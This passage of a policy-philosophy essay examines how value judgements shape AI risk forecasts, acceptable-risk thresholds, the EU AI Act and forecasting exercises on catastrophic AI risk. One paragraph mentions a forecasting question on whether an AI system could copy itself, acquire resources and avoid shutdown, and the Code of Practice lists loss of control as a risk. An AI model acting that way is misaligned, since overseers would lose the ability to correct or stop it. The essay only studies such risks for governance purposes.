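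Betz's remedy is to weaken the claim until the evidence fully supports it. Advisers can give a range instead of a single number, repeat an analysis with several models and significance levels, or make the result conditional on an assumption. They need not give probabilities, and he criticises Jeffrey and Winsberg for assuming they must. He cites guidance for authors at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which distinguishes six levels of understanding. Scientists may report only that they understand a process poorly at the lowest level, and can give a full probability distribution at the highest.

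Douglas had already answered a simpler version of this proposal in her 2009 book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*. A statement of uncertainty can also be wrong, and she considers it a moral judgement to decide that this further uncertainty is too small to matter. Betz replies that a sufficiently cautious statement is as certain as the fact that plutonium is toxic or that the Earth is round, and he thinks officials can ignore any remaining doubt.

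*The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, argues that the IPCC still has to "translate" its claims, so the objection applies to its work too. Sikorski (2024), in *Values Bias and Replicability*, supports hedging and argues that research becomes inconsistent when scientists with different values let those values influence their methods. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, respond to a defence of value-free risk assessment by arguing that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

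Hedging can greatly reduce the influence of an adviser's values, but it may make the advice less useful. An evaluator could say with near certainty that a new model might help someone shut down a hospital network, and that delaying the model might lead to deaths. Regulators choosing between these dangers need to know which is more likely, and the evaluator can tell them only by making a stronger claim that is more likely to be wrong. Critics of Betz's approach also worry that governments will ignore hedged advice. Betz takes the worry seriously, though he says nobody has provided detailed evidence for it.

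Betz's approach is most useful when the whole range lies on one side of a regulator's threshold. If the evidence supports a range of 2% to 8%, regulator A, whose threshold is below 2%, can act, and regulator B, whose threshold is above 8%, can decline. Neither needs the evaluator to choose a number within the range. If B's threshold were 5%, she would have to ask for a narrower range or decide how to act on the wide one.

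### Where values enter a misuse forecast

The forecast of a deadly outbreak in 2028 shows how many choices a single number can contain.

| Choice | In the 2028 forecast | A possible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Harm counted | Deaths and economic damage | Lasting illness, or loss of trust in government |
| Severity cut-off | 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion | 50 deaths, close to California's threshold |
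| Scenario | AI and safeguards as forecasters expect them to be | AI that lets half of non-experts make influenza virus |
| Experts | Superforecasters, virologists and biosecurity experts | Only virologists, or only superforecasters |
| Way of combining answers | Median | Mean |
| Point or range | 0.3% | The middle half of the answers, from 0.005% to 1% |

The harm, the cut-off and the scenario define the question a forecast answers. The scenario includes the baseline for comparison, which can make a model's marginal risk look large or small. These choices reflect what someone considers important. Betz could accept that, since a forecaster may give a value-free answer to a question that someone else chose for political reasons. The danger is that readers will forget the question. An official who cited 0.3% as "the risk of AI misuse" would be using a figure that excludes every smaller attack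 and includes accidental laboratory leaks.

A forecast depends on which experts are asked, how their answers are combined, and whether the result is given as a point or a range. Suppose five forecasters give probabilities of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. The median is 0.3% and the mean is about 1.3%. Regulator A, whose threshold is 1%, would adopt the rule if she saw the mean and reject it if she saw the median. A record of past forecasts might show which method is more accurate, and then the choice would be mostly technical. Without such a record, someone has to decide whether it is worse to ignore one correct warning or to let one mistaken forecaster raise the whole estimate.

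Choosing which experts to ask can also involve a value judgement. Before the laboratory trial, an organiser who especially feared missing a danger might have preferred to ask the virologists because they know more about viruses, but their forecasts were the least accurate.

In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) find similar choices in the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, including how to define a risk, how to measure and combine risks, and what level of risk to accept. People also disagree about how to define harms such as a loss of privacy or dignity. Deaths are easier to define and therefore easier to forecast, but relying on death counts may lead regulators to neglect harms that are harder to count.

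### Definitions of artificial general intelligence

Values can also enter through the name of an event, especially in forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that no definition of AGI is neutral, because intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that both describes behaviour and evaluates it, as "health" does. This argument does not depend on how harmful errors would be.

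OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that this definition treats other work as less important. One test for AGI requires a machine to make coffee in an ordinary American home, which takes physical skill, while a definition by Google DeepMind researchers leaves out physical tasks. A forecaster could predict AGI within three years on one definition and within 20 on another without contradicting themselves.

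Inductive risk adds a further problem once someone has chosen a definition. Suppose a law imposed stricter duties on any company that built AGI, using OpenAI's definition. Officials would have to decide how much evidence they needed to conclude that a system outperformed people at most valuable work. Deciding too early would burden a company needlessly, while waiting for proof might mean the duties applied too late. A law that specified a test score would leave officials less to decide, but the legislature would still have to choose the score.

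### Why value-laden does not mean merely an opinion

A forecast can depend on value judgements and still be more than an opinion, because values and evidence play different roles. Carl Hempel, who introduced the term "inductive risk" in 1965, held that value judgements can neither support nor undermine a hypothesis, and matter only in deciding how much support is enough. Douglas agrees that "I want X to be true, therefore X is true" is a bad argument, in science as elsewhere.

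In her later work, Douglas distinguishes two roles for values. A value plays a direct role if a scientist treats it as a reason to believe something, and an indirect role if it affects how much evidence the scientist requires. Douglas allows only the indirect role when scientists assess evidence. *Towards a direct role for values in the heart of science* (2025) quotes her remark that "Values are not evidence; wishing does not make it so", but challenges this restriction. Her distinction still explains why a regulator can admit that values influenced a forecast without treating every forecast as equally good.

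The pathologists who read the dioxin slides disagreed about borderline growths, and their values may have affected their classifications. But in all three readings, rats given the two higher doses had significantly more tumours than rats given none, and rats given the lowest dose did not. A pathologist's concern for public health or for the paper industry could change some of the tumour counts, but not that pattern.

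Events can also show that a forecast was wrong, whatever values influenced it. The laboratory trial contradicted both the superforecasters and the virologists, and its result didn't depend on which error each group feared more. Before the outcome is known, other people can repeat the calculation with a different panel or a different method of combining answers. If the estimated risk stays above a regulator's threshold each time, she has a good reason to rely on the forecast even if she dislikes the forecasters' politics.

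These checks are much weaker for human extinction by 2100. The event has not happened, the evidence is consistent with estimates that differ by a factor of 100 or more, and changing who is on the panel can move the estimate above or below almost any threshold. A forecaster's values could account for much of her estimate, and neither she nor anyone else would be able to tell. Extinction forecasts are closer to opinion than forecasts of next year's cybercrime losses are, mainly because so little evidence constrains them.

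## Attempts to keep estimates and values apart in practice

Even if forecasters cannot keep values entirely out of their estimates, institutions can decide in advance who answers which question. A government can state how much risk it will accept before anyone estimates the risk. Forecasters can also divide the work, or do it alongside people who disagree with them. Any of these arrangements may separate the estimate from the value judgement, or only move the judgement to where fewer people notice it.

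### From a stated risk to a safeguard

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that decisions start from an acceptable-risk threshold, a stated level of probability and severity above which a developer must change or stop what it is doing. Developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which specify the capabilities at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Capabilities are easier to test than risks, but a capability threshold alone doesn't show how much risk the developer has accepted.

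The proposal connects the two kinds of threshold in four steps:

1. A regulator or company states the risk threshold.
2. Analysts build a risk model, which traces the paths from a model's capabilities to the harm.
3. They use it to find the capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold.
4. They identify safeguards that would bring the risk back below it.

For example, suppose a regulator decides that no model may raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack that kills 50 people by more than 1 in 1,000. Analysts estimate that ten skilled groups a year would use the model to attack hospitals, and that one in 50 successful break-ins would be that deadly. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by as much as half a percentage point (10 × 0.005 × 1/50 = 0.001). Evaluators look for the test score at which a model starts to give that much help, and this score becomes the capability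 threshold. If a safeguard kept nine of the ten groups from using the model, the developer could release a model that added as much as 5 percentage points.

In principle, the 1 in 1,000 is the only value judgement here, and the rest is estimation. But nobody knows whether ten groups or a hundred would attack, and a cautious analyst may choose a hundred because that lowers the permitted help to 0.05 points. The regulator can prevent this only by also stating how cautious the analysts should be.

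Koessler and her co-authors therefore say that risk thresholds should for now "inform" decisions without determining them. Risk is hard to estimate because rare disasters are difficult to forecast, and because companies know most about their models while governments know more about attackers. If thresholds determined decisions, companies would also have a reason to produce low estimates. Until estimates improve, they would have companies rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to help set those.

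Even a loose threshold has advantages. A company that states its limit before seeing the estimate cannot so easily decide afterwards that the result is acceptable. Using the same units for cyberattacks and biological weapons can also show that a company is tolerating far more risk from one than from the other.

However, a threshold that only informs a decision leaves room for another value judgement at the end. The paper accepts that a company will also consider whether a competitor is about to release a similar model. A company could exceed its threshold, decide that the estimate was unreliable and go ahead. The paper suggests that crossing the threshold could oblige the company to run deeper evaluations or notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto. Notifying a regulator seems the better safeguard, because a board shares many of the managers' commercial interests.

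Company practice still falls short of this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that developers often leave out the safety margin that the European Code requires. When a model crosses a threshold, some companies stop the release and others add safeguards. No one has settled how to combine separate risks, or whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model whose other risks are low. In American aviation, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration rather than manufacturers sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

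### Britain's tolerability figures

British safety regulators have published their thresholds for decades. For nuclear plants, they divide a member of the public's yearly risk of death into three bands:

| Yearly risk of death | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk, or normally stop |
| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 | Reduce the risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth |
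| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Usually nothing more, since the risk is "broadly acceptable" |

The gross-disproportion test applies in the middle band. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has no fixed formula for it, but its guidance cites figures from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant. For risks to the public, those figures set the limit on costs at about twice the benefit when the risk was low and about ten times when it was high. When the risk is high, a company might therefore have to spend up to £10 million on a safeguard worth £1 million.

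Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the $50 million testing rule discussed earlier had to cut the yearly chance of a $1.5 billion catastrophe by 3.3 percentage points to justify its cost. With a factor of ten, a cut of 0.33 points would be enough. A regulator that uses the factor leaves the forecast unchanged and states openly how strongly it prefers safety to savings.

The thresholds are value judgements too. Regulators have defended them partly by comparing them with risks that people accept in daily life, such as driving, although people choose to drive and a hospital patient has not chosen to be exposed to the risks of a frontier model. Countries also set very different thresholds. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people was 1 in a million under a British rule for transporting dangerous substances, and 1 in 100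 billion under a Swiss rule for fixed installations and tunnels.

The Dutch nuclear regulator builds its dislike of large disasters into a formula. It allows an accident that kills 10 people once in 100,000 years, one that kills 100 people once in 10 million years, and one that kills 1,000 people once in a billion years. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. A regulator that cared only about the expected number of deaths would require it to be ten times rarer.

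Regulators could not simply copy such numbers for AI, because a nuclear plant mainly endangers people who live nearby, while a widely used model might endanger a whole country. If everyone in a population of 69 million faced a 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year, about 6,900 people would die annually.

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the HSE proposed treating the risk of an accident killing at least 50 people as intolerable if its yearly chance exceeded 1 in 5,000. The expert forecasts reported earlier imply a chance of roughly 3% a year that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. That is about 150 times the HSE's limit, but that limit was meant for a single industrial site, while the forecast covers every AI system in the world. Someone would have to decide whether a limit applied to one model, one company or the whole industry, and that choice could easily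 matter more than any improvement in the forecast.

### Who judges a risk acceptable under the AI Act

Koessler and her co-authors think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set a threshold, because the public bears much of the risk. European law has mostly not set one. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) examined the Commission's draft rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The draft required companies to reduce risks "as far as possible", taking account of the "state of the art", until the remaining risk was acceptable.

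The history of medical devices suggests that a strict-sounding requirement to reduce risks "as far as possible" can hide a value judgement. An international standard once let manufacturers consider costs when they reduced risks. The European Commission objected in 2010, and a revised European version left no room for economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then complained that nobody knew when to stop reducing a risk. Companies still weighed safety against money, but they now had a reason not to show it, and some consultants told clients to keep their cost-benefit analysis in a separate document.

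In practice, certifiers came to accept state-of-the-art measures as evidence that a manufacturer had done everything possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected the same for AI, which would give the committees that write technical standards great influence. Engineers can say which safeguards exist and how well they work, but members of a standards committee have no special authority to make the value judgment of whether a remaining chance of wrongly rejecting a job applicant is acceptable.

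The two scholars preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced a reasonableness standard and allowed companies to weigh costs against benefits. This standard still requires a value judgement, but companies must give reasons to defend their decisions. The scholars also wanted detailed guidance from regulators and a real say for the people affected.

The final Act, adopted in 2024, is a compromise. Article 9 covers only risks that design or technical information can "reasonably" reduce, and requires companies to reduce those risks "as far as technically feasible". The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify who judges or by what measure. Under Article 8, compliance still takes account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. A company that follows an official European standard covering a requirement is presumed to comply with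 it.

The AI standards may leave companies to decide what risk is acceptable. The medical device standard requires each manufacturer to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify a level. Ziosi and colleagues describe general risk management in the same way, with each organisation comparing its risks against criteria it set itself. If the AI standards follow this pattern, the legislature will have handed a public choice to a committee, and the committee will have handed it to the company selling the system. Companies developing frontier models get this choice more directly, since the Code already lets signatories set their own criteria and the AI Office has no published threshold to hold them to.

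### Scenario writers and underwriters

A threshold is useful only if someone has thought of the danger and estimated it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving these two tasks to different people. One group would write detailed stories of AI catastrophes that have never happened, and insurance underwriters would estimate how likely and how costly each one would be.

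The idea comes from American terrorism insurance. The US Treasury gives insurers a precise scenario, such as a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and asks what they would have to pay out. An AI version would work in rounds:

1. An agency writes a catastrophe scenario, including the decisions that could have prevented it.
2. Underwriters estimate its probability and the losses.
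3. They also update their estimates for any real events that have occurred meanwhile.
4. The agency combines the figures into a revised estimate of the total risk.
5. It publishes the scenario and the estimate.
6. It writes a new scenario and the process starts again.

The paper's formal model compares this process with an analyst who mainly studies past events. Let λ be how often an imagined catastrophe would occur, ξ its average cost, and π the chance that the analyst thinks of it anyway. On average, the analyst underestimates the yearly loss by (1 − π)λξ. If a $10 billion disaster would happen once in 100 years and the analyst has a 30% chance of considering it, the shortfall is $70 million a year. The analyst also underestimates how much losses could vary from year to year. The process helps most in the early rounds, before other people think of the same dangers.

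Much of this result comes directly from the model's assumptions. One is that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero, which is generous when no such catastrophe has ever occurred. An estimate that leaves out a real danger will be too low. The terrorism exercise is also a weaker precedent than it looks, because in the Atlanta example the Treasury asks only for estimates of losses, and the probability of an AI attack is probably harder to estimate than the losses.

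The separation helps most when a scenario is frightening. An author who has spent weeks imagining a disaster may come to think it likely, while an underwriter who did not write the scenario can give it a very low probability. But Carpenter and colleagues show that if the underwriters are as anxious as the author, one inflated estimate can push the total over a regulator's limit, especially in the first few rounds. They warn against choosing the strictest rule just because someone has imagined the end of the world.

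Values still affect the work of both the agency and the underwriters. The agency chooses which catastrophes to write about, and may prefer dramatic ones or ones its staff understand. The underwriters count the losses they are asked to count, which in the Atlanta exercise were property damage, lost business and the medical expenses covered by workers' compensation. An estimate could cover all of these accurately and still omit the losses of residents who had no policy. The model also leaves out the benefits of AI and assumes a decision-maker with no special dislike of large losses, so a regulator could not use it alone to decide whether to restrict an AI model.

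### An experiment in structured disagreement

Another approach is to bring together people whose estimates conflict and find out why they disagree. In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute did this with 11 experts in relevant fields who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks debating and looking for questions, answerable by 2030, whose answers would most change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) gives the results, in which "existential catastrophe" means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

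| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.1% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Eight weeks of argument hardly narrowed the gap. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Different expectations for the next few years also explained little of it. One of the best questions was whether independent evaluators would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer could be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1 of 20 percentage points.

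The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, although that question also covered less extreme outcomes, such as a large fall in population. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about how soon AI could become so dangerous and whether people would respond in time. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and wanted strong evidence before expecting otherwise. The concerned group thought AI more capable than humans would be dangerous by default.

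The institute asked for probabilities, so how much each participant would mind a catastrophe should not have mattered. But the participants still disagreed about which side had to prove its case, and this affected their estimates. The same question looked like a value judgement when regulators faced it, which makes it harder to assign facts to experts and values to politicians. The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so the study can't show how common either view is. The groups also had different professional backgrounds, which may account for some of the gap.

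A regulator could still learn from such an exercise. Reporting both final medians, with the starting assumption behind each, would be more honest than averaging them to about 10%, which is far from what either group believed. The regulator could then check whether the proposed rule makes sense under both estimates.

### Opening both questions to a wider public

In *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance*, Amodio draws the more radical conclusion that governments should stop trying to separate facts from values when they regulate AI. She relies on post-normal science, which the philosophers Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz developed in the early 1990s, mainly for environmental policy. It applies when "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high, and decisions urgent". In ordinary policymaking, officials assume that specialists can establish the facts and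 that a sensible decision will follow. Under post-normal conditions, specialists cannot establish enough facts, and their choices about what to measure already favour some interests over others.

Her argument is strongest for what risk analysts called "zero-infinity" dangers, where the probability is close to zero and the damage almost unlimited. Small changes in the assumptions can make the calculated risk trivial or overwhelming, so an official choosing between two technical estimates is in effect deciding how much uncertainty people should have to live with.

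The remedy is an "extended peer community", in which people other than the usual experts examine both the evidence and the goals. For the cyberattack test, this might include nurses, hospital technicians and patients. They could say how much harm a week without computers would do, which is partly a question of values. They might also know that a hospital's backup system has never worked, a fact that could be missing from a risk model written in a laboratory.

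Amodio finds a contradiction in the AI Act. The Act recognises that AI is unpredictable, but regulates it through risk categories, conformity checks and technical standards, all of which assume that someone can know the risks in advance. She fears that companies will dominate the standards committees and turn their priorities into apparently objective requirements. Fraser and Bello y Villarino have a similar worry, but they would keep the technical process and give it better oversight, while Amodio wants other kinds of knowledge to shape the process itself.

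One objection is that opening the facts to everyone also opens them to people with a commercial interest, as tobacco companies had. A defender can answer that wider review is meant to improve the evidence, not to decide facts by vote, and that companies already have more access than anyone else. The reply is fair, but someone still has to choose the members and decide what happens when a patient group and a laboratory disagree about a measurement. Ziosi and colleagues note that many AI risk frameworks call for public participation, but that methods for involving the people affected remain limited or underused.

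In *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!* (2023), Ljupcho Grozdanovski and Jérôme De Cooman argue that evidence had too little influence on the Commission's proposal for the Act, whereas Amodio thinks the Act depends too much on experts. They say the proposal's risk categories owe more to the EU's commitment to fundamental rights than to empirical findings about the harm AI was causing. The law was called "risk-based", but nobody had derived its list of risks from data on how often each harm occurred or how bad it was.

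A legislature can legitimately ban a practice without measuring its risk, as with social scoring, but it should then defend the ban as a matter of rights. Calling the ban a response to measured risk invites people to look for measurements that do not exist. The Code of Practice raises a similar issue for frontier models. It requires signatories to assess four dangers in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The evidence on these is very uneven, and finding that one was less likely than officials had thought would not by itself remove it from the list.
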